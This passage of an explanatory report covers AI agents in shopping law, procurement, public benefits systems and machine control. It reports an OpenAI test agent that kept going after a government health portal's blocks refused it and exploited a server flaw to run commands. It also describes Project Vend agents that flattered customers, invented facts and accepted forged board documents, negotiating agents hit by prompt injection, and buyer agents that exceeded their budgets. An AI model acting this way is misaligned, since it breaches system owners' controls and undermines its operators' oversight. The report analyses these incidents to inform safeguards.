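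The result is clear, but it doesn't reflect who was in control. The customer chose the goal, and Perplexity's servers worked out how to navigate the site. If a company moved the browser from the customer's laptop to its own data centre, the legal answer might change even though the agent would buy the same things. OpenAI's cloud browser already runs remotely and contacts websites from there. The National Law Review lists other designs that courts might treat differently, including agents that act without a specific instruction and agents whose provider controls the login.

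The court expressly left open whether different facts could show that Perplexity had enough control to count as entering the site itself. Law professor Eric Goldman says in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) that companies now face an undefined legal line, which is likely to lead to inconsistent rulings and expensive defences.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

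### How a shop can still refuse

The August ruling removed one legal option, at least against agents built like Comet. In a footnote, the judges wrote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. Contract claims can be effective. LinkedIn lost in the Ninth Circuit when it used the CFAA against hiQ, a company that copied public profiles. But according to Ropes & Gray, a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

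A website can also bring a contract claim against the customer, who accepted the terms. Goldman sees a difficult trade-off. If every website could attach legal penalties to its preferences, people would have to study each site's terms before letting software visit it. But Amazon had stated its wishes very clearly, and server owners need some way to keep out hostile traffic.

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Users who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords and that anything a user shares goes into secure storage. An Amazon spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, which the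 spokesperson said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

The comparison with delivery apps is a fair argument for requiring agents to identify themselves. It is a less convincing argument for banning them completely, because a delivery app sells under its own name, while Muse's user is already Amazon's customer. A technical block works only while the shop can recognise the agent, and Amazon says its first block on Comet lasted less than a day.

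The lawsuit continues. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, saying that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what it had told the judges. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing in November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December, the judge had cut some of the amended claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. If requests from those devices pass through Perplexity's servers, the main reason for the August ruling would not apply to them.

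The hospital can avoid most of this uncertainty by getting written permission from its suppliers to use a purchasing agent, and preferably access to an API as well. A supplier that has agreed to take orders from an agent can't easily complain later that the agent was trespassing.

### An agent that runs a shop

An agent that is allowed to trade may still trade badly. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web for products, decide what to stock, set prices, keep notes on its finances and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could also email Andon Labs, whose staff did the physical work and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

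| | Phase one, spring 2025 | Phase two, later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 |
| What the agents controlled | Stock, prices, orders and messages to customers | The same, with better records of costs and customers, in three cities |
| Result | The shop's worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800 | Weeks with a loss mostly disappeared |
| Typical errors | Selling below cost, giving discounts to anyone who asked, inventing facts | Agreeing to unlawful deals, believing false claims of authority |

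In the first phase, a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It invented an account for customers to pay into. It bought metal cubes at customers' request, then sold them at a loss. It also gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, though they made up about 99% of its customers. If a drink costs the shop $2 and sells for $2.50, the discount lowers the price to about $1.88, and the shop loses about 12 cents on each sale. A per-call check that refused any price below cost could have prevented such sales.

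For the second phase, Anthropic added an AI manager called Seymour Cash to supervise Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The two agents ran on similar models and seem to have shared a tendency to please people, so Seymour wasn't a very independent check on Claudius. Routine procedures helped more, such as making Claudius look up the price and delivery time before it promised anything to a customer.

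The later errors were harder to catch with a price limit. Claudius expressed enthusiasm for a contract to buy onions at a fixed price for later delivery until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. It offered an employee a security guard job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. After a confused vote on the manager's name, it accepted a human employee as its new chief executive.

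Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* did more damage when Anthropic installed a version of the shop in their newsroom. They talked the agent into giving away most of its stock, including a games console. When Seymour was added to restore order, they forged documents showing that a board meeting had suspended its authority, and the agents accepted them. Joanna Stern's article about the experiment, *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), reported a loss of hundreds of dollars. A fraudster would try as hard as the journalists did, though a hospital's suppliers probably wouldn't. An agent should identify its managers from a setting that only the operator can change, not from documents it receives.

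Project Vend involved one small business whose customers enjoyed testing the agent. Anthropic also changed the model, the tools and the management between phases, so nobody can tell how much each change improved the results. The project does show that an agent can get most everyday sales right and still agree to things no shopkeeper would.

### Negotiating with suppliers

Automated negotiation with suppliers is older than current language-model agents. In January 2021, Walmart began a trial of Pactum's chatbot in Canada. Walmart chose suppliers of goods for its own use, such as shopping carts, whose contracts its human buyers were usually too busy to negotiate. Walmart decided beforehand what it could trade. For example, the chatbot might offer faster payment or more secure terms in exchange for a discount.

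*How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022), by Remko Van Hoek and colleagues, reports that the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the 89 suppliers, compared with a target of 20%, in an average of 11 days. Walmart saved 1.5% on average and got more time to pay. After it extended the system to other countries, the agreement rate rose to 68% and the average saving to 3%. One of the paper's authors was a Walmart executive. The savings are measured against the old terms, not against what a human buyer would have achieved.

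Suppose the hospital's small orders come to €9.5 million a year. If it got new terms on 64% of that spending and saved 1.5%, it would save

€9,500,000 × 0.64 × 0.015 = €91,200

a year. No buyer has time to haggle over 190 small orders a day, so most of this would be money the hospital now leaves on the table. A supplier may recover some of it, though, by raising its prices before the chatbot's next visit.

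Newer systems let a language model negotiate freely, sometimes with another model. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues invited people to write instructions for negotiating agents, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. Warm agents reached agreement more often, while dominant agents tended to claim more of the value when they did agree. Some participants used tactics that would make no sense against a person, including prompt injection.

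In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues simulated consumer purchases in which both the buyer and the seller used an agent. Stronger models got better deals. Some buyers' agents agreed to prices above the budget in their instructions. The hospital should therefore put its highest acceptable price in the per-call check. If the hospital can avoid telling the model that figure, the supplier's agent can't get it from the model.

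### How ordering systems amplify swings

Each of these agents might order sensibly and still cause trouble for the others. Swings in customer demand often lead to much larger swings in orders for companies further up a supply chain, which economists call the bullwhip effect.

Suppose several hospitals together use 100 boxes of gloves a day. They order from a distributor, which orders from a wholesaler, which orders from a factory. An agent at each stage replaces what went out that day and keeps two days' stock, judged by that day's demand. Its rule is

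order = today's demand + 2 × (today's demand − yesterday's demand).

Use then rises to 110 boxes a day and stays there.

| Day | Gloves used | Hospitals order | Distributor orders | Wholesaler orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First day | 110 | 130 | 190 | 370 |
| Second day | 110 | 110 | 70 | 0 |

The hospitals order 130 boxes, 110 to replace what they used and 20 to build up their stock. The distributor's agent treats all 130 as new demand and orders 190, and the wholesaler's agent repeats the mistake on a larger scale. A 10% increase in use has become a 270% increase in orders at the factory. The next day, the rule gives the wholesaler a negative order, so it orders nothing. The factory might hire extra workers one day and send them home the next, even though hospitals are using gloves at a steady rate.

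The agents could make the swings much smaller by reacting to a longer average. In *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000), Frank Chen and colleagues worked out how much. If demand varies at random, an agent that holds L days' stock and bases its forecast on the last p days multiplies the variance of orders (a measure of how widely they swing) by

1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

With two days' stock and a forecast based on one day, this comes to 1 + 4 + 8 = 13. With a ten-day average, it is 1 + 0.4 + 0.08 = 1.48. An agent that responds instantly to every new figure can make the factory's work much harder than a buyer who places the same order every week, even though the agent may look more efficient.

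Sharing information also helps. If the distributor and wholesaler had known that hospitals were using only 110 boxes, each would have added only 20 boxes to its own stock. They would have ordered 150 and 170 on the first day, and 110 each on the second.

Shortages make the problem worse. An agent that expects to receive half of what it orders may order twice as much, or place the same order with two suppliers and cancel one later. Free cancellation protects the hospital from its own mistakes, but it also makes over-ordering cheap. In *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), Hau Lee and colleagues recommend that suppliers allocate scarce goods according to each customer's past purchases, so that customers gain nothing by inflating their current orders.

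Language models don't necessarily do worse than people here. Carol Long and colleagues tested them on the beer game, a classroom exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each place orders without seeing the whole chain. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (2025) reports that the best arrangements of AI agents cut total costs by up to 67% compared with teams of students. The result varied with the model and the information the agents received. The game is also designed to catch out beginners, so students are easy to beat, and a company's existing ordering software might do better than both the students and the agents. The hospital's order caps would limit only its own contribution to a swing in orders, whereas a supplier sees the orders of all its customers.

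### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A supplier's knowledge of its customers matters most when the goods are dangerous. Companies make synthetic DNA to order for research and medicine, and a few of the sequences customers could request come from dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier is well placed to check orders because it sees them before any DNA is made. It can apply the same check whether an order comes from a scientist, a purchasing department or an automated laboratory, and it doesn't need to know which AI model, if any, was involved.

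Careful suppliers compare the requested sequence with lists of sequences of concern, and they verify who the customer is and whether that customer has a legitimate use for it. A trained person reviews orders that raise a concern, and the supplier can ask for more information, refuse the order or contact the authorities. Verifying the customer is more important when an agent places the order. The supplier needs to identify the person and institution responsible, since a valid account shows only that someone once passed the check.

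Much of the screening of gene synthesis orders is voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, agree to screen both sequences and customers. The group has said its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, but that estimate is old and hard to verify. Governments have mostly relied on guidance and on conditions attached to research funding, although binding rules are under discussion.

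| Place | Position at the start of 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Guidance from the health department, updated in 2023 | Nobody; it is voluntary |
| United States | A 2024 framework for federally funded research, under revision | Buyers who use federal money |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody; it is voluntary |
| European Union | A proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025 | Suppliers, if it becomes law |

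The American framework would have required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules for suppliers. A funding condition can influence much of the market because many laboratories depend on federal grants, but it doesn't apply to private buyers without them.

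A customer refused by one supplier can try another that doesn't screen. Checks cost money and delay orders, so a supplier that skips them can charge less and deliver sooner. Suppliers may be reluctant to warn each other, because customers' orders are confidential. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a way for them to share information about potentially malicious customers. A national screening law would put domestic suppliers on an equal footing, but affecting suppliers abroad would also require import controls or agreements with other countries. Machines that let laboratories make their own DNA create a similar problem, so the 2024 framework also covered the machines' manufacturers.

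## Public services

A person whose benefits office makes a mistake cannot switch to another one. The same office decides the case, collects any money it says is owed, and often holds the records that would prove the mistake.

A government agency's own system may decide a case or act on it, for example by stopping a payment. The agency may also offer the public an AI agent that helps with a task such as finding work. Agents that the agency doesn't control may use its website on behalf of citizens or others. The best evidence on automated decisions comes from two older systems, in Australia and Michigan, that followed fixed rules and contained no language model.

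### Robodebt

Many Australians on benefits must report their earnings every fortnight, and each fortnight's benefit depends on that fortnight's earnings. Between 2015 and 2019, the government ran a debt recovery scheme that became known as Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry, described it in its report of July 2023. In outline:

1. A computer compared the earnings a person had reported with the annual figure her employer had given the tax office.
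2. If the two didn't match, a letter told her to check the annual figure online.
3. If she didn't reply, or confirmed the annual figure without giving fortnightly details, the system divided it evenly across the fortnights it covered.
4. The system recalculated her benefits from these averages and claimed back the difference.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. She reports everything correctly and owes nothing. Her annual earnings are A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that removes 50 cents of benefit for every dollar earned above A$100, the system concludes that she was entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. It claims back

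13 × A$450 = A$5,850.

Before Robodebt, staff were expected to investigate mismatches and could ask employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old from a company that had closed. If they couldn't, the system treated its estimate as correct.

Australian law required the agency to use what people had actually earned in each fortnight, which an average doesn't show. Automation wasn't the legal problem, because the law already let computer programs make social security decisions. The Commission found that government lawyers had raised the problem with averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. According to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment approving a settlement, the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it.

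### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. For almost two years, the system could accuse people of fraud without anyone at the agency looking at the case. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court set out the claimants' account of how it worked.

Employers reported wages by quarter, and MiDAS could spread those wages evenly over the 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and was then laid off would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the eight for which she truthfully reported no earnings. MiDAS then sent multiple-choice questions to her online account, which she might have stopped checking once she found work. If she didn't answer within ten days, the system found her guilty of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment, so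 a person who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest.

The agency later reviewed its findings. In the first 22,427 fully automated cases it looked at, 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. Its fuller figures cover 62,784 cases:

| How the agency had made the finding | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Staff may have handled different kinds of cases from those MiDAS decided alone, so the gap between the 85% and 44% error rates doesn't measure how much staff helped. But 44% is far too high an error rate for accusations of fraud, and it shows that having an employee somewhere in the process can provide little protection.

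### Where a check would have worked

Both schemes turned a weak clue into a debt through the same sequence, and a check at any stage could have stopped it.

| Stage | What went wrong | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Data match | An average stood in for actual earnings | Getting the pay records for each fortnight or week |
| Notice | The letter or message didn't explain the calculation, or never reached the person | Showing the calculation and confirming that she received it |
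| Decision | Silence counted as proof | Refusing to create a debt without evidence of the overpayment |
| Collection | The agency took money from wages, benefits or tax refunds | Waiting until the person had had a chance to appeal |

The easiest check would have been to pick 20 automated findings at random and telephone the employers before sending the first letter. Michigan's staff could have done this without understanding the software, and they could have expected about 17 of the findings to be wrong.

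An agency that uses a language model can build the evidence rule into its per-call check. If the model called a tool named create_debt, for example, the software would refuse the call unless it included payroll records for the period in question. The model couldn't substitute its own estimate. Salfeld-Nebgen proposes this kind of outside evidence for prescriptions. The check wouldn't help if officials wrote the wrong rule, as Australia's did, so somebody also has to compare the rule with the law.

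### What fair process requires

The law on what a public agency owes the people it acts against long predates AI, and its first requirement is legal authority. An agency needs the power to make a decision and to let a machine make it, and the machine must apply the test set out in law. The UK has allowed computers to decide social security claims since 1998, provided that an official is responsible for the computer, but this doesn't permit a computer to apply the wrong test.

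Notice has to reach the person in time for her to respond. An agency can record when it sent a message far more easily than whether anyone read it, and MiDAS shows the danger of assuming that a message sent is a message read. Before stopping someone's benefit, an AI agent could check whether she has opened her account in the past month. If she hasn't, it could pass the case to an employee who will telephone or write to her.

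The notice also needs to give reasons she can check. "Our records show a discrepancy" gives her nothing to dispute, while "we assumed you earned A$1,000 in the fortnight to 14 March" lets her find the mistake at once. A language model can write a fluent explanation of a decision that other software made on different grounds, so the reasons should come from the stored inputs and the rule the system applied. The model should at most put those reasons into plain language. In a 2025 case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

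A human reviewer needs the power to change the result and enough time to use that power. She also has to examine the evidence independently, because people over-trust automated results. A reviewer of a Robodebt case who only checked that the computer had divided A$26,000 by 26 correctly would have confirmed the debt.

Suspension during an appeal is the most contested of these requirements. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their payments, since they may have nothing else to live on. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards. The court weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards against the burden on the government. If collection waits for the appeal, some people will spend money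 they really owe. But with error rates like Michigan's, an agency will have to return most of the money it collects early, perhaps after the person has missed her rent. A new automated system has no record of accuracy, so there is good reason to suspend collection during appeals at least until it has one.

### Article 22 and the UK's reform

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The UK copied the article when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

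| | EU: GDPR Article 22 | UK: after the 2025 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | People have a right not to be subject to such decisions | Organisations may make them if they provide safeguards |
| When they are allowed | A contract needs the decision, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents | On most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data |
| Sensitive data, such as health records | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest | Still restricted, on similar grounds |
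| Safeguards | At least human intervention, a chance to give one's view and a right to contest; an authorising law must set suitable safeguards of its own | Information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a right to contest |
| Human involvement | The decision must not be "solely" automated | The involvement must be "meaningful" |

The UK's change matters most to companies. A lender or employer that once had to fit one of three exceptions can now automate more freely, as long as it provides the safeguards. Benefits offices gain less, because British social security law already authorised computers to make decisions, and the restrictions still apply to decisions that use health data, such as those on disability claims. But a minister can now adjust parts of the rules by regulation, without a new act of Parliament.

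How both laws apply depends on how much of a decision is automated. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a benefits office couldn't avoid Article 22 by having a clerk follow a fraud score almost every time. Under UK law, the outcome would depend on whether the clerk's involvement was meaningful. Neither law sets a minimum review time or refusal rate, so an agency that wants to prove its reviewers' involvement is meaningful needs figures like those the hospital keeps on its buyers.

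The safeguards also begin too late for some people. A right to contest a decision helps only people who know about it and can write an appeal. Many of Michigan's claimants learned of the decisions against them only when the state took their wages. Neither the EU's article nor the UK's replacement requires an agency to stop collecting money while it reconsiders a decision. The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that assess eligibility for public benefits.

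### Agents that agencies offer the public

Governments have been more cautious with AI that citizens use directly. In January 2026, the UK announced that Anthropic would help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. It would first help jobseekers with career advice and finding work. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, use is optional and the department expected a pilot later that year. City AM's *Whitehall leans on AI to fix failing public services* describes a limited rollout before any wider one. The Decoder's *UK government taps Anthropic AI to help citizens find jobs* adds that users can opt out at any time and that the government wants to eventually be able to run the system itself.

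No evaluation of the jobseekers' pilot appears to have been published. GOV.UK Chat, a separate tool, joined the GOV.UK app in May 2026 and uses more than 80,000 pages of official guidance to answer questions. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* says early trials found that demand was highest for help with tax, driving and benefits, and cites research suggesting that the tool could answer up to half of callers' questions. That figure doesn't measure how many answers are correct. The Government Digital Service reported in January 2024 that nearly 70% of users in an early pilot found the answers useful, but that the answers weren't accurate enough for a government website and a few were invented. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the newer version needs its own published figures.

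The Department for Work and Pensions wants a conversational system for benefit calls, with a contract worth up to £23.4 million that was due to start in July 2026. TechRadar's *UK Government department to use AI in benefits claims* says the system would route callers to the right employee and offer some of them self-service instead. It does not decide anyone's benefit, but a caller it sends to the wrong place may miss a deadline. The department should therefore count how many people who needed an employee reached one, as well as how many calls the system avoided.

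All three British systems mostly inform or recommend. In September 2025, Ukraine launched an assistant that can also act, Diia.AI, in its public services portal. Its first service was income certificates, which users can request in the chat. This is a sensible first action to automate, since the certificate goes to the person who asked for it and the state can issue another if something goes wrong.

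Benefit applications would be harder for an AI agent to handle, because an applicant usually signs a declaration that her answers are true and may face a penalty if they aren't. If the agency's agent fills in "no other income" because she didn't mention any, she is responsible for a statement she never made. The agent should prepare the form and have her confirm each fact that affects her entitlement.

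An agency's AI agent also has to be clear about whom it acts for. A jobseeker might tell a career adviser that she turned down a job because of the night shifts. If the benefits office learned this, it might reduce her payments. People can speak freely to the agent only if its credentials don't let it pass such things on and the agency tells them so.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI was testing the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have. ABC Color's *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026) says the agent's task was to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the state of Victoria.

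The agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare statistics portal, which researchers use for aggregate figures. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying, "There were blocks which were clearly coming back [and] telling the AI agent, 'no'."

A flaw in the portal let visitors run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent used it to read parts of the program's files and settings, list other files, and create a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, personal information or credentials. ABC Color, in its report on the hearing in October, said the agent did consult credentials. The public record doesn't settle which is right. Officials described the direct harm as minor.

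Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November to show how slowly the warning was passed on.

| Date in Canberra | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emailed an address for cybersecurity tips from the public | 83 |
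| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff noticed the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learned of it | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing old test runs after the attack on Hugging Face. It then spent 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", in words quoted by ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The agency, which had not noticed the break-in itself, took another nine days to get the news to the top of government. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that when Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, he said the investigation would also look at the agency's failure to notice it.

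OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October alongside representatives of Anthropic, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. He apologised and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. OpenAI now promises to notify affected organisations immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Kwon also supported mandatory reporting of breaches.

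On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review whose full report it has kept secret. It plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents rapidly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Officials will also study a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. The recommendation on mandatory reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government "consider" it, though The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents it as decided. Nobody has announced a deadline for such reports.

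It remains unclear whether anyone broke the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law. It also says the federal police opened no investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime, so the lack of an investigation doesn't prove that the breach was legal.

The agency needed to repair or retire an old server to prevent the break-in, and the minister responsible has since asked for its data to be moved to a newer government platform. Rules about registered agents or delegated authority would not have stopped the agent, because it never logged in. OpenAI could also have blocked the agent, for example by letting it send only ordinary search requests to outside websites during the test.

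### Too many applications

AI agents that obey every rule could still overwhelm a public service. Forms, queues and fees limit demand, whether or not anyone intended them to. Suppose an office can decide 500 appeals a week and receives 400. If free AI agents help people file twice as many, the backlog grows by 300 a week, and after ten weeks someone with an urgent case has to wait behind 3,000 other appeals.

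Software has flooded a public process before. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million of them with automated software. This required no AI, and a false name was enough to take part in the consultation. There appears to be no documented case so far of AI agents overwhelming a benefits or permits office.

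A rise in applications may also be good news. Many people who qualify for help never claim it because the forms are too difficult, and an agent that completes the forms would help some of them apply. A fee or a harder form would deter them again. An agency can instead limit duplicates by allowing each identified person one open application, however many agents apply on their behalf. It should still keep a telephone line and a counter for people without an agent, whose cases will otherwise wait behind everyone else's.

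## Machines, laboratories and vehicles

Controls on an AI system's physical actions have to work before the harm or within moments of it, because reversing the action does not undo the damage. If a system sets a water pump too high and a pipe bursts above an operating theatre, the hospital can turn the pump down, but the ceiling will already have collapsed. By contrast, an office that wrongly stops someone's benefit can pay her the arrears later.

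Delay matters more when an AI system controls a machine than when it makes purchases. A purchasing agent can wait two seconds for a model's answer, but a car at 100 km/h travels 56 metres in that time. Machines also depend on sensors, which can drift, freeze or get dirty, and a model that reasons correctly from a wrong reading can still choose the wrong setting.

Stopping a machine or moving it out of the way can also be dangerous. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Engineers therefore define a safe state for each machine, a condition in which it can remain without hurting anyone. A saw is usually safe when it is off, but a hospital ventilator may need to keep running on fixed settings while an alarm calls a nurse.

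### A pump with three layers

Industry usually separates the software that looks for better settings from the equipment that keeps people safe. Suppose a hospital pump sends water to the upper floors at 4 bar (one bar is roughly atmospheric pressure), and an AI system adjusts the pressure to save electricity. The oldest pipes may burst above 6 bar.

1. The AI proposes a pressure.
2. A controller, which is simple software with fixed limits, accepts only settings between 3.5 and 4.5 bar and changes the pressure by at most 0.1 bar a minute. It runs the pump and reads a pressure gauge many times a second.
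3. A separate safety switch with its own gauge stops the pump at 5.5 bar and starts a standby pump, which has a mechanical regulator fixed at 4 bar. The AI has no connection to either.

| What goes wrong | What happens |
|---|---|
| The AI proposes 40 bar instead of 4.0 | The controller refuses and keeps the last accepted setting |
| The AI proposes 4.5 bar when 4.0 would do | The pressure rises over five minutes, which wastes electricity but breaks nothing |
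| The AI switches between 3.5 and 4.5 bar every minute | The pressure moves by only 0.1 bar each way |
| The AI stops responding | After two minutes, the controller returns to 4.0 bar |
| The controller's gauge freezes at 3.9 bar | The safety switch stops the pump at 5.5 bar |

The frozen gauge is the most dangerous of these faults. Its reading stays at 3.9 bar, 0.1 bar below the target, so the controller keeps speeding up the pump and the real pressure climbs. The AI and the controller both receive a normal reading. Only the switch can detect the problem, because it uses a separate gauge.

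Suppose a dangerous rise in pressure occurs once in ten years, and the switch fails to work one time in 100. A burst pipe should then occur about once in 1,000 years:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year.

But that calculation assumes that the controller and the switch fail independently. If a fifth of the dangerous rises start with a faulty gauge, and the hospital saved money by connecting the switch to the same gauge, the switch will miss all of those. The rate becomes

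0.02 + 0.08 × 0.01 = 0.0208 a year,

or about once in 48 years. No improvement in the AI model would make up for the missing second gauge.

The limits also hold if a maintenance email contains a prompt injection, since the model can still only change the pressure within the band. They work less well when one AI controls several machines. An AI that also operates the valves could close several at once and cause a surge, even though every setting is within its own band. The controller then also needs limits on combinations of settings.

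### The December 2025 guidance

Nine security agencies from seven countries, with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed first, have published joint advice on AI in operational technology, the systems that run plants, utilities and buildings. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings because they are unreliable and tend to invent plausible data.

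The guidance describes an arrangement that many plants already use. Predictive models trained on sensor data run close to the machines, for example to detect early signs of a fault, while language models are used in the office on data exported from the plant. The agencies prefer systems that send data out of the plant without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. If the hospital's AI read a copy of the pump data and an engineer entered its recommendations, an attacker who took over the model would have no direct route to the pump.

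Where AI controls equipment, CISA and its partners advise keeping a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before staff notice them. But a person can't approve every adjustment to a pump that changes speed every few seconds, so it makes more sense for an engineer to approve the range of allowed speeds and any change to the controller's logic. CISA and its partners also recommend safe operating limits, a threshold for returning to non-AI control, and a separate identity for the AI in the logs.

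Returning to manual control works only if someone still knows how to run the pump. The agencies warn that staff may lose this skill and recommend training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or their own senses. They also tell buyers to ask vendors whether a product works without a constant internet connection and whether the operator can switch off its AI features.

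The guidance is voluntary, and operators must work out for themselves how wide a band should be or how much delay is safe. According to the document, most international technical standards for AI are designed for office computing. No direct successor appears to have come out by late November 2026. In May, CISA (2026) and several partners released guidance on AI agents in general. In October, the US National Security Agency published advice on verifying every user and device in operational technology. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* still refers readers to the December 2025 guidance for AI.

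### GPT-5 and the protein laboratory

A laboratory can give an AI system more freedom than a water plant can, because a failed experiment in a small plastic well usually wastes only the materials. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced an experiment that used this freedom. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe connecting GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston to find a cheaper recipe for making a protein with the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells.

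| Who or what | Its part in the work |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Chose the ingredients and their amounts, analysed the results, suggested new ingredients |
| Validation software | Rejected designs with the wrong layout, missing controls, unavailable ingredients or forbidden volumes |
| Ginkgo's robots | Mixed the reactions, kept them warm and measured the protein |
| Staff | Wrote the robots' procedures, prepared and loaded materials, improved unreliable solutions, decided which new ingredients to buy |

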